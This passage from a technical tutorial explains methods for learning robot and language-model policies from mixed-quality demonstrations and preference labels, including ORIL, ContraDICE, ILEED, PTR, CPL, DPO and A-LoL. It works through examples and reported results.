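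Suppose half the unlabelled recordings are good. A frame that only good recordings reach, such as the nut sitting squarely on the rod, is then twice as common in E as in U. The original loss would give it a score of 0.67, and the corrected loss gives it 1. Reaching for the nut is equally common in both sets and gets 0.5 under both losses, while a frame that occurs only in failures gets 0. The correction keeps the ranking the same but widens the gap between the scores for reaching and finishing from 0.17 to 0.5. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout. If only a quarter of the recordings were good, reaching should get 0.25, and keeping η at 0.5 would again make the gap too small.

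The correction doesn't stop the network from memorising which frames are in E. On a trusted frame, the corrected loss is proportional to −log R + log(1 − R), which falls without limit as R approaches 1. ORIL therefore also alters the training images at random and trains R on only half the unlabelled recordings, a partial version of cross-fitting. As an alternative to the correction, Żołna and colleagues tested a penalty that applies when R can distinguish the sets from the first ten observations of an episode. No skilled behaviour has occurred by then, so the distinction must rest on something else, such as the lighting.

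The ORIL experiments used four simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 8,000 recorded episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as trusted demonstrations. The table gives average returns, where 400 would mean that the task was complete at every step. A flat reward assigns 1 to every trusted frame and 0 to every other frame, as would a classifier that had memorised the data.

| Task | Cloning, trusted only | Cloning, everything | Flat reward | Classifier, uncorrected | Classifier, corrected | True reward |
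|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 158 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 146 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 103 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 210 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

Most of the gain over a flat reward comes from having a classifier that generalises, and the correction adds a smaller amount on three of the tasks. ORIL comes close to training with the true reward on Box but not on Slide. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the dataset for a walking task by adding episodes from poor policies, ORIL's score hardly changed (829 to 836), while the score from cloning everything fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid running task, both lost about a quarter of their score. This is a favourable test because the team used the true reward to select the trusted episodes, whereas someone with no reward has to choose them by eye.

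Selecting demonstrations only for success may not be strict enough. In *Beyond Success*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined 327 demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. All of them succeed, but only 148 met the team's criteria for careful execution, such as accurate placement without collisions.

### A classifier as the weight

ORIL has to train a value network on top of its classifier. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) avoid that step in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* by using the classifier's output directly in the imitation weights. Their classifier d sees the action as well as the situation, and uses the same correction for good behaviour hidden in the unlabelled set. It also receives log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. A policy that has begun to learn from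 the trusted demonstrations gives their actions high probability, which helps the classifier find similar actions in the unlabelled set. The weights are:

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \alpha - \dfrac{\eta}{d(1-d)} & \text{trusted} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1-d} & \text{unlabelled} \end{cases}$$

Xu and colleagues clip d to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights on unlabelled actions range from 1.1 to 10. An action with the lowest d still gets a ninth of the weight of one with the highest. If 10% of the unlabelled actions are good and the classifier is perfect, the good ones carry only half of the unlabelled weight. The constant α sets how much the trusted demonstrations count. The derivation allows any α of at least 1, but with η = 0.5, α must exceed about 5.6 to keep every trusted weight positive. With a smaller α, training would push the policy away from some of the trusted actions.

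*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that when the policy is fed into the classifier, the output is no longer guaranteed to estimate how common each action is among the trusted demonstrations. In its experiments, discriminator-weighted cloning did well on only one of two kinds of unlabelled data. A simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier on situations and actions alone and weights by the ratio of frequencies, did well on both. Classifiers can also suffer when the two sets differ greatly in size. Unlabelled data is easy to collect, and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) notes that a classifier trained on few trusted demonstrations and many unlabelled ones tends to develop a biased boundary between them.

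All these weights measure resemblance to the trusted set. A good action therefore gets a low weight if no trusted operator took it, or if no trusted operator was ever in that situation.

### Adding demonstrations of what to avoid

A classifier trained only on good examples can't tell an unusual action from a dangerous one. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a third set, B, of recordings that someone has marked as undesirable. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and let d^G and d^B be the same shares for the good and bad demonstrations. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for the policy that minimises:

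$$D_{KL}(d^\pi \| d^G) - \alpha\, D_{KL}(d^\pi \| d^B)$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the good demonstrations and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. Subtracting one divergence from another usually gives a problem with many false optima. Hoang and colleagues prove that this one stays convex, and so has none, as long as α is at most 1. Rearranging the objective produces a score for each recorded action:

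$$\Psi = \log r_G - \alpha \log r_B$$

Here r_G is the action's frequency among the good demonstrations divided by its frequency in the good and unlabelled data together, and r_B is the same ratio for the bad demonstrations. Two classifiers estimate these ratios, since an output of c for an action implies a ratio of c/(1 − c).

Suppose dropping the nut is half as common in the good set as in the combined data and twice as common in the bad set. With α = 0.5, its score is −1.04. If reaching for the nut is twice as common in both the good and bad sets as in the combined data, its score is +0.35, so the policy still learns to reach. With α = 1, that score would be zero.

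ContraDICE learns Q-values from these scores and clones each action with weight exp(Q/β). It leaves out V(s) on the grounds that estimating V adds noise. As in reward-weighted regression, situations with high values then count for more. Hoang and colleagues report clearly better results without V(s), whereas removing it from AWR made results much worse. One possible reason is that high Q-values here mark situations that lead to behaviour like the good demonstrations, so the extra weight helps filter the data.

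The experiments used 18 simulated datasets for walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. In the walking tasks, the good set was a single expert recording, the bad set was ten recordings from a poor policy, and the unlabelled set contained that policy's whole dataset plus 30 more expert recordings. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, and a version without the bad set averaged 78.8. The best earlier method that used only good and unlabelled data scored 56.6. An adaptation of discriminator-weighted cloning that also used the bad set scored 9.2, so the extra labels don't always help.

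The gain from 78.8 to 94.1 may be larger than it would be with human data. In these tests, the bad recordings came from the same source as most of the unlabelled ones, so ten examples covered nearly everything the policy had to avoid. Human mistakes are more varied, and a person who marks a whole recording as undesirable also marks the competent actions in it. Hoang and colleagues list their reliance on well-labelled demonstrations as a limitation.

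### Inferring skill from who made the recording

Sometimes nobody can pick out a trusted set, but the files do record who was operating the robot. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use those identities to estimate each person's skill and a shared policy at the same time. Their method is called ILEED, and the skill of person i in situation s is:

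$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big)$$

The network f converts the situation into a short list of features, the vector ω_i represents the person, and the logistic function σ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. If the features were "grasping" and "placing", an operator with ω = (2, −1) would have a skill of 0.88 when grasping and 0.27 when placing, a difference that a single grade such as robomimic's "worse" can't express.

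ILEED models a lack of skill as randomness. In a simple version with n possible actions, person i follows the shared policy π with probability ρ_i(s) and otherwise picks at random:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a|s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}$$

Training chooses π, f and every ω_i to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows that each example trains π with an implicit weight of ρπ/(ρπ + (1 − ρ)/n), the probability that the action was deliberate. With ten possible actions and a skill of ρ = 0.27, an action has a weight of 0.75 if π gives it 80% probability and 0.07 if π gives it 2%. An unskilled operator's action therefore gets a high weight if the policy already favors it.

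The results are positive but modest. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robomimic, simple grid worlds and chess, with an average improvement of 7% and a maximum of 60%. On a grid with obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues report scores of 0.90 to 0.94 for ILEED in four tests, compared with 0.18 to 0.80 for plain cloning. According to the paper's discussion, they had not yet compared estimated skill with true skill where skill varies by situation, so the skill estimates are less well tested than the policies.

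#### When the data can reveal skill

Suppose there are two possible actions, and one operator takes the better one 90% of the time while another takes it 70%. Skills of 0.8 and 0.4 fit these records if the shared policy always takes the better action. Skills of 1 and 0.5 fit just as well if the shared policy takes it 90% of the time. The data shows that the first operator is twice as skilled as the second, but not how skilled either is.

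Even that comparison requires operators who face similar situations. If only one person ever starts with the nut at the far edge of the table, the model can't distinguish expert actions from random ones there unless it assumes that the person's skill carries over from other situations. The short feature list f(s) builds in that assumption, because a model with a separate skill for every person in every situation could fit any data.

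Maximum likelihood also determines which behaviour the model treats as skilled, and it favours the one that fits the most data. In the crooked-nut example, people push straight down in twelve recordings and straighten the nut first in eight. Suppose each person always does the same thing. If pushing is the expert action and the people who straighten are treated as acting at random, the data have a probability of (1/2)⁸. If straightening is the expert action, the probability is (1/2)¹², which is sixteen times smaller. Maximum likelihood therefore selects pushing as the expert action. The trained policy always pushes and succeeds in 25% of attempts, compared with 45% for plain cloning.

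When most demonstrators share an error, ILEED can make the policy worse than copying all demonstrators equally would. Shared errors are common, because everyone who uses a laggy video feed will overshoot in the same way. A minority of demonstrators who pass an obstacle on the other side would also look unskilled, although their route is just as good.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), a successor by the same lead author, drops the assumption that mistakes are only random. It models each person as pursuing a slightly wrong reward and acting with some randomness. This can explain an operator who consistently cares too much about speed. It still can't correct a bias that everyone shares, because the recordings would look the same if the biased goal were the real one.

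### Recognising an action by its outcome

Posterior-Transition Reweighting (PTR) requires neither trusted demonstrations nor names. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, score each short sequence of actions by how well a network can recognise what happened next:

1. Take the camera image recorded some time after the actions and compress it into a list of features.
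2. Mix it with decoys, which are later images from other examples.
3. Give a small scoring network the situation and the actions, and have it assign each candidate a probability of being the real outcome.
4. Compare the probability p̂ of the real outcome with chance, which is 1/N for N candidates.

The score and the weight are:

$$T = \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1/N}, \qquad w = \text{clip}\big(e^{T/\beta},\; 0.25,\; 4\big)$$

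With 100 candidates and the initial β of 1.5, a probability of 1% is chance level and gives a weight of 1. A probability of 0.3% gives 0.45, 4% gives 2.5, and 8% or more gives the maximum of 4. The weight is normalised within each batch and then multiplied by the ordinary flow-matching loss.

In training, the average score settled at about 2.8 to 3.8, depending on the dataset, while β drifted down to about 1.2. Even the lowest of these averages is well above the cap, so a typical example gets the maximum weight. Once the weights are normalised, such examples count only slightly more than they would in plain cloning. In practice, PTR works mostly as a soft filter that reduces the weight of examples with unrecognisable outcomes.

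Without the cap, some weights exceeded 10 and average success on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, fell from 55.6% to 49.1%. That is lower than the 54.2% reached by plain cloning, which uses no weights.

#### Results in simulation and on 12 real tasks

On clean simulated data, PTR made almost no difference. It scored 97.8% on LIBERO, where plain cloning scored 98.3%, and its 1.4-point lead on RoboCasa could be due to chance. PTR helped more when Zhang and colleagues damaged the training data. They added noise to the actions in 30% of recordings, cut 25% of them short and gave 20% the wrong instruction. With all three kinds of damage, cloning fell to 85.4% on LIBERO and 36.4% on RoboCasa, while PTR scored 91.0% and 45.8%.

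The real tasks used three robots with dexterous hands and included pouring water, wiping a board and stacking bowls. Each policy had 20 trials on each of 12 tasks.

| Training data | Cloning (%) | PTR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each robot | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| One policy for all robots and simulations | 50.0 | 63.8 |

With separate policies, PTR's lead is 15 successes in 240 trials, which could be luck. Its lead of 33 successes with pooled data is much less likely to be luck, and PTR did better on all 12 tasks. Pooling makes cloning average over robots that need different movements for similar-looking scenes, so weighting has more to correct. PTR also gives the policy a short memory of earlier steps, which the cloned policies in the table lack. In simulation, that memory alone made little difference on clean data, but its effect on the real robots is unknown.

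#### A distinctive outcome is not always a good one

Zhang and colleagues argue that skilled actions have distinctive consequences, while the outcomes of hesitant or clumsy ones are hard to trace back to them. They prove that, with an ideal scoring network and very many decoys, the average score equals the KL divergence between the outcomes that follow the action and those in the decoy pool. This divergence measures how much knowing the action helps predict what happens next, but not whether the result was wanted.

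An operator who opens the gripper too early, in mid-air, drops the nut on the floor. A network given that action should easily pick out the next image, which shows an empty gripper and the fallen nut, so the drop would get a weight close to 4. A careful operator who lowers the nut the last few millimetres barely changes the image, so the network could easily mistake decoys from nearby moments in other recordings for the real outcome. PTR would then give the drop more weight than the careful placement. Advantages depend on the return that follows, so they would rank the careful placement higher.

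The tests with damaged data don't show how often this happens. Random noise and wrong instructions both weaken the link between the network's input and the outcome, which the score detects, but a deliberate or habitual failure leaves that link intact. A more direct test would add recordings of clean, repeatable failures and check whether their weights fall.

Pauses are another uncertain case. After a pause, the correct image is the one most like the present image, which is easy to find among decoys from other rooms but hard to find among decoys from similar scenes. PTR raises the share of similar-scene decoys to as much as half during training and also trains the scoring network to prefer the real actions over actions swapped in from other examples. Both changes make the score depend more on the action and less on the background.

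### A clumsy attempt followed by a skilful recovery

Suppose an operator pushes the crooked nut down and jams it, then lifts it, straightens it and seats it. A good policy should learn the recovery but not the push. The table shows the weight each method would tend to give the push and the recovery.

| Method | The push | The recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advantages | low | high |
| ORIL | low | high, if the value network is accurate |
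| Discriminator-weighted cloning | low | low, unless trusted operators also recover |
| ContraDICE | low | high, unless the bad set contains similar recoveries |
| ILEED | high, if most operators push | uncertain, if few others ever jam the nut |
| PTR | high, if the jam is easy to see | high, if the result is easy to see |

ORIL accounts for what an action leads to, whereas discriminator-weighted cloning scores each step only by its resemblance to the trusted set. If the trusted operators never jam the nut, both classifiers give the jammed nut a low score. But ORIL's value network can learn that lifting and straightening leads back to frames with high rewards, so those actions score higher than the alternatives available from a jam. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes the more general point that weights based on the expert's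 distribution waste useful demonstrations outside it, which advantage weights would keep. *Beyond Success* also criticises methods that reweight a dataset without considering long-term consequences.

The easiest fix for discriminator-weighted cloning is probably to add some recoveries to the trusted set, for instance by asking a skilled operator to start from a jammed nut. ILEED needs several people to record that same situation so that it can compare their demonstrations. More recordings of either kind wouldn't help PTR, because its score would still contain no information about which outcome the operator wanted.

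## Turning preference labels into advantages

PTR can be used to identify the outcome of an action, but not whether anyone wanted that outcome. Preference labels provide this information, because a labeller choosing between a dropped nut and a seated one will pick the seated one. However, each label applies to a pair of whole clips, while advantage weighting requires a number for every action.

### Rewards first, then weights

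The older route from labels to weights has two stages, a reward model and then ordinary offline reinforcement learning:

1. Cut the recordings into clips of equal length, called segments, and ask people which of two segments is better.
2. Train a network r(s,a) whose summed outputs predict their answers.
3. Use the network to give a reward to every recorded step, including steps that nobody compared.
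4. Estimate Q(s,a) and V(s) from those rewards, for instance with IQL, and weight each action by exp(A/β).

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward of a segment σ as its score:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right]\right)}$$

A single label doesn't show which step of a segment was bad, so the network has to infer that from many comparisons. If segments with a second grasp usually lose, the network assigns low rewards to the steps around that grasp.

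Preference labels on equal-length segments can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step. The better pair of operators in the Square dataset averaged 185 steps and the worse pair 357, so their average returns are −185 and −357. A network that adds 2 to every reward makes the same predictions about equal-length segments, but the returns become +185 and +357, and weighting would then favour the slower operators. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that this summed-reward approach failed catastrophically on tasks that end at a goal unless corrected. One correction is to treat a finished recording as continuing with steps of zero reward and to include segments that run past the end, so that the labels record whether people prefer finishing to carrying on.

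### Ranked demonstrations

Labellers can also rank whole demonstrations. Each pair in a ranking is a preference label, so a ranking of 20 demonstrations gives 190 labels. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such a ranking and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning. On Atari games, T-REX did better than the suboptimal demonstrator and tolerated modest errors in the ranking. It could also learn without human labels, from the attempts of a slowly improving learner, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones.

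T-REX can surpass its demonstrations because its reward network extrapolates. If higher-ranked recordings get further through a game, the network can learn to reward progress beyond the point any of them reached. A policy trained by playing the game can then pursue that reward. Advantage weighting on a fixed dataset would gain less, because it can only choose among recorded actions.

The grades in robomimic could also serve as a ranking, and with 100 demonstrations per grade they would give 30,000 labels without further labelling work. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations from a "worse" operator produced better policies than those from an "okay" one, so the 2,500 labels comparing those two people would be doubtful. *Learning to Discern* (2023) also applies preference learning to demonstrations from varied people, and combines it with representation learning, which trains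 a network to summarise raw recordings as useful features.

### Summed reward or regret

The two-stage route assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from s under the best possible policy, and let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return if that policy takes over after action a. The optimal advantage is:

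$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage, A\*, is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. The advantages in earlier sections used the average contributor as their baseline, so good actions could score above zero. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. The regret model uses the same logistic formula as before, with A\* in place of r.

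In Knox and colleagues' simplest example, each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split of labels. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The segments' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of labels will favour the segment that approaches the goal.

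The models can also rank two segments in opposite orders. In the crooked-nut example, one operator might straighten the nut but still jam it, while another pushes straight down and succeeds by luck. Their total rewards are 0 and 1, so the summed-reward model ranks the push higher. The best policy always straightens the nut, which gives a V\* of 0.75. Straightening therefore has no regret and pushing has a regret of 0.5, so the regret model ranks the failed attempt higher.

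*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers a third model, based on the change in expected return, which is the reward within the segment plus V\* at its end minus V\* at its start. The table shows how often each model predicts that labellers will choose the first segment.

| Comparison | Summed reward (%) | Change in expected return (%) | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
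| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away | 50 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlucky straightening, or lucky push | 27 | 27 | 62 |

To find out which model fits real people's preferences, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

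The regret model predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It gave the recorded choice a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% and 50%. The improvement is consistent but modest, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained. In a more direct test, Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same difference in total reward, and people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

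When the team divided the preferences into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model did. With larger sets, both models worked well. The team had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than moving at random without it.

The study shows that people care where a segment starts and ends (the first row of the table above). It could not test whether they ignore luck (the second row), because every move in the delivery game had a predictable result. This matters for advantage weighting because labels that reward lucky outcomes would bring back the problem that Q-values are meant to solve. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is presented in the interface. The regret model also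 depends on labellers recognising good play, which is less likely when they have never operated the robot.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

Most software for learning from preferences assumes people compare summed reward. If they compare regret instead, the network it trains will approximate A\* rather than r, and the program will then use it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake does no harm if the network matches A\* exactly. The best action in every state then has a reward of zero and all others have negative rewards, so the best policy stays the same.

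The same holds for advantage weights. A\* equals the true reward plus the change in V\*. Huang and colleagues used this kind of shaping with RynnValue, and when it is exact, it leaves every advantage unchanged. In the crooked-nut example, pushing now has a reward of −0.5 and straightening a reward of 0, so the average over the twelve pushes and eight straightenings is −0.3. The advantages are therefore −0.2 for pushing and +0.3 for straightening, the same as with the original success reward.

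Using A\* as a reward can make learning easier because each step's reward already shows whether the action was good. Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm in small grid tasks needed less practice with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

A learned A\* has errors, though, so the best action in a state may get a reward above or below zero. If the agent can return to the same state with a positive total reward, it gets more reward by repeating that loop forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the episode, even when the task is to keep going. Across 1,080 runs, treating the learned advantage as a reward changed performance in only 75, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted whether the change helped or hurt.

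A weighted policy can't produce an endless loop that nobody recorded. But an operator who opens the gripper and grasps again has made a small loop, and a positive error in that loop would raise the return of recordings with extra grasps. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the second stage and taking the action with the highest learned advantage. This is easy in a grid with four moves but much harder for a robot arm with continuous actions.

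### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid that search by training the policy itself on the labels. Their method, CPL, has no reward network and no value network. It relies on a fact about problems where the policy earns a bonus for staying random. The objective is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - \beta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right]$$

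An unlikely action has a large −log π, so the second term rewards variety, and β sets how much. In one situation, the policy has to maximise:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big(Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a|s)\big)$$

Here Q\* includes later bonuses as well as later rewards. The same method as in the derivation of the advantage weight, with a multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\beta)}$$

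Putting this policy back into the objective gives the highest value it can reach:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_b \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\beta)$$

The denominator of the policy is therefore exp(V\*(s)/β). Subtracting V\* from Q\* and taking logarithms leaves:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

In the earlier example with Q-values of 10, 8 and 3, β = 2 gives V\* = 10.67 and advantages of −0.67, −2.67 and −7.67. Dividing these by 2 and taking exponentials gives the same probabilities as before, 72%, 26% and 2%. Even the best action has a slightly negative advantage because V\* includes the bonus for variety.

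CPL substitutes β log π for A\* in the regret model:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[L(\sigma^+) - L(\sigma^-)]}}, \qquad L(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

Here σ⁺ is the preferred segment, σ⁻ is the rejected one, and L(σ) is the discounted sum of the log-probabilities of a segment's actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is ordinary supervised learning. The arbitrary constant that was a problem for the reward network can't arise here, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

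Suppose labellers compare straightening the nut with pushing it, and choose straightening in eight of ten comparisons. If those are the only two actions, the best-fitting policy straightens 80% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.5. Unlike advantage weighting, CPL also directly lowers the probability of the rejected actions.

This creates a risk when some actions never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues give an example where labellers split evenly between two actions and a third is never compared. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits the labels as well as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, because only the ratio between the first two matters. To address this, they multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the first policy gives each label a probability of 0.41 and the second only 0.24, so training favours the policy that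 stays with recorded actions.

#### CPL against the two-stage route

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward to the preferences and then runs IQL. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with data from policies that succeeded about half the time. With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five tasks when the policy received exact positions. When the policy received camera images, CPL and P-IQL were about equal on most tasks. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, and CPL had less than a quarter as many parameters.

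CPL's lead grew when every pair of segments had a label, but 2,500 segments make more than three million pairs, too many for people to label. The labels came from a program that measured regret, so these tests assume that CPL's model of preferences is right.

A smaller experiment used real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping. In the table, a score of about 100 is expert level. The Preference Transformer is another two-stage method, which trains a larger reward network and then runs IQL.

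| Data | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mediocre and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, early training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, early training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL clearly won on one dataset and clearly lost on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect it lost because the single labeller followed fixed rules that don't resemble regret. With so few labels, they also had to train a separate network to predict the labeller's choices and use it to label many more pairs, which gives up some of CPL's simplicity. The results don't show that skipping the value network produces a better policy, although it does reduce the compute needed for training.

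CPL needs log π for every action in a segment, which takes a lot of computation for diffusion and flow-matching policies. Related pairwise methods exist for those policies, but two of them did worse than cloning the corrections in the SimPT experiments. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates CPL's argument for problems that penalise distance from a reference policy μ, where the optimal advantage becomes β log(π\*/μ).

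### Advantages for language models

For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole answer y. A reward model gives the answer a score r(x,y), and the episode ends. V(x) is the average score of the model's answers to that prompt, so:

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

With only one step, V(x) depends on no later decisions, so estimating it requires no bootstrapping. But every word in an answer gets the same advantage, including any mistakes in an otherwise good answer.

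The dispute over regret also matters less here. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both segments start in the same situation, have predictable results and end the episode. Two answers to one prompt meet those conditions if the conversation ends there. They may not in a longer conversation, because an answer affects what the user writes next. Developers trained early chat models as if each answer were the last. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but correct if it is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for what follows.

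### Why the baseline cancels in a pair

If a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, the baseline drops out:

$$A(x,y_1) - A(x,y_2) = \big(r(x,y_1) - V(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) - V(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

A method that trains on pairs therefore doesn't need V(x). The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both changes from a reference model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the segments are one step long and begin in the same situation.

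Because V(x) cancels, the labels also contain no information about it. If a reward model is trained on such pairs, adding 5 to its scores for every answer to one prompt and subtracting 5 for every answer to another would not change its predictions, so its scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt.

Advantage weighting is pointwise, meaning it gives each answer its own weight, so these differences between prompts matter. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt score 3 and 1. The table shows each answer's share of the total weight at β = 1.

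| Answer | Score | Share with weight exp(r) (%) | Share with weight exp(A) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 9 | 73.0 | 30.9 |
| Easy prompt, worse | 8 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
| Hard prompt, better | 3 | 0.2 | 50.9 |
| Hard prompt, worse | 1 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Without the baseline, the model learns almost nothing from the hard prompt. As with robot data, an error in V(x) changes the balance between prompts but not the ranking of answers within a prompt, while a filter can discard good answers. For example, keeping only answers that score above the overall average of 5.25 would keep both answers to the easy prompt and neither answer to the hard one.

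V\* does not cancel in this way for robot segments that begin in different situations. If one clip starts with the nut above the rod and the other with the nut across the table, V\* differs between them, so a method has to account for how favourable each start was.

### Leftover Lunch

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, applied advantage weighting to fixed collections of text. Their method, A-LoL, first clones the data to obtain a reference model. A small added network then learns to predict the average score of the reference model's answers to a prompt. It trains on separate validation prompts, so, as in cross-fitting, it can't memorise the answers it will later judge. A-LoL discards every answer with a negative advantage and gives the rest the weight:

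$$w = A(x,y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The ratio compares the model in training with the reference model, and A-LoL clips it to keep it near 1. The weight rises linearly with the advantage instead of exponentially, so one overestimated score does less damage. Linear weighting also makes the baseline more important. Scores of 9 and 8 would give two answers nearly equal weight if used directly, but subtracting a baseline of 8.5 keeps the first answer and drops the second.

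The main test used 143,000 conversations from a public dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, where people had marked the better of two final answers. All the methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. DPO trained on both answers, while the other methods in the table trained only on the preferred ones. A separate, larger reward model scored the results.

| Method | Average score | Average length |
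|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighting by score | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| Weighting by advantage, without the ratio | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

Replacing the score with the advantage added 1.6 points, which includes the effect of dropping about a third of the preferred answers. DPO scored highest, but its answers were much longer and its results varied more between training runs. When human judges compared a sample of answers with the dataset's preferred ones for helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5% and lost 30.7%, while DPO won 47.8% and lost 42.8%. With about 130 comparisons per method, the difference in wins could be due to chance. Weighting by advantage seems to have come close to DPO and may have matched it.

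Baheti and colleagues also trained a smaller model on either 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies or 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL scored 3.15 with the upvoted replies and 3.14 with the downvoted ones. Baheti and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the filter, which removed 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones. But the cloned reference models had scored 2.93 and 2.87, so by this measure the downvoted data was hardly worse to begin with. A-LoL improved on cloning with either dataset, but the test is weaker evidence that it can learn well from bad data.

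### Direct Advantage Regression

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, so the average score of its answers can replace a learned V(x). *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) samples K answers to each prompt, has another AI model score them, and subtracts the average from each score. Any constant that the scorer adds to all the answers to one prompt then cancels exactly, as it does in a pair. A robot can't easily do this, since nobody can put it back in precisely the same situation K times.

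Their method, DAR, limits how far the policy can move from two models, the original π_ref and the current π_t. Let α and β be the strengths of the first and second limits, and let T be their sum. Let ρ be the original model's probability of giving the answer divided by the current model's. The same kind of derivation as for AWR gives the weight:

$$w = \rho^{\,\alpha/T}\, e^{A(x,y)/T}$$

The sum T acts as the temperature. If α equals β and the current model is four times as likely as the original to give some answer, the first factor halves that answer's weight. DAR also rescales the advantages in each batch and caps the final weight. After each update, it samples new answers from the improved model.

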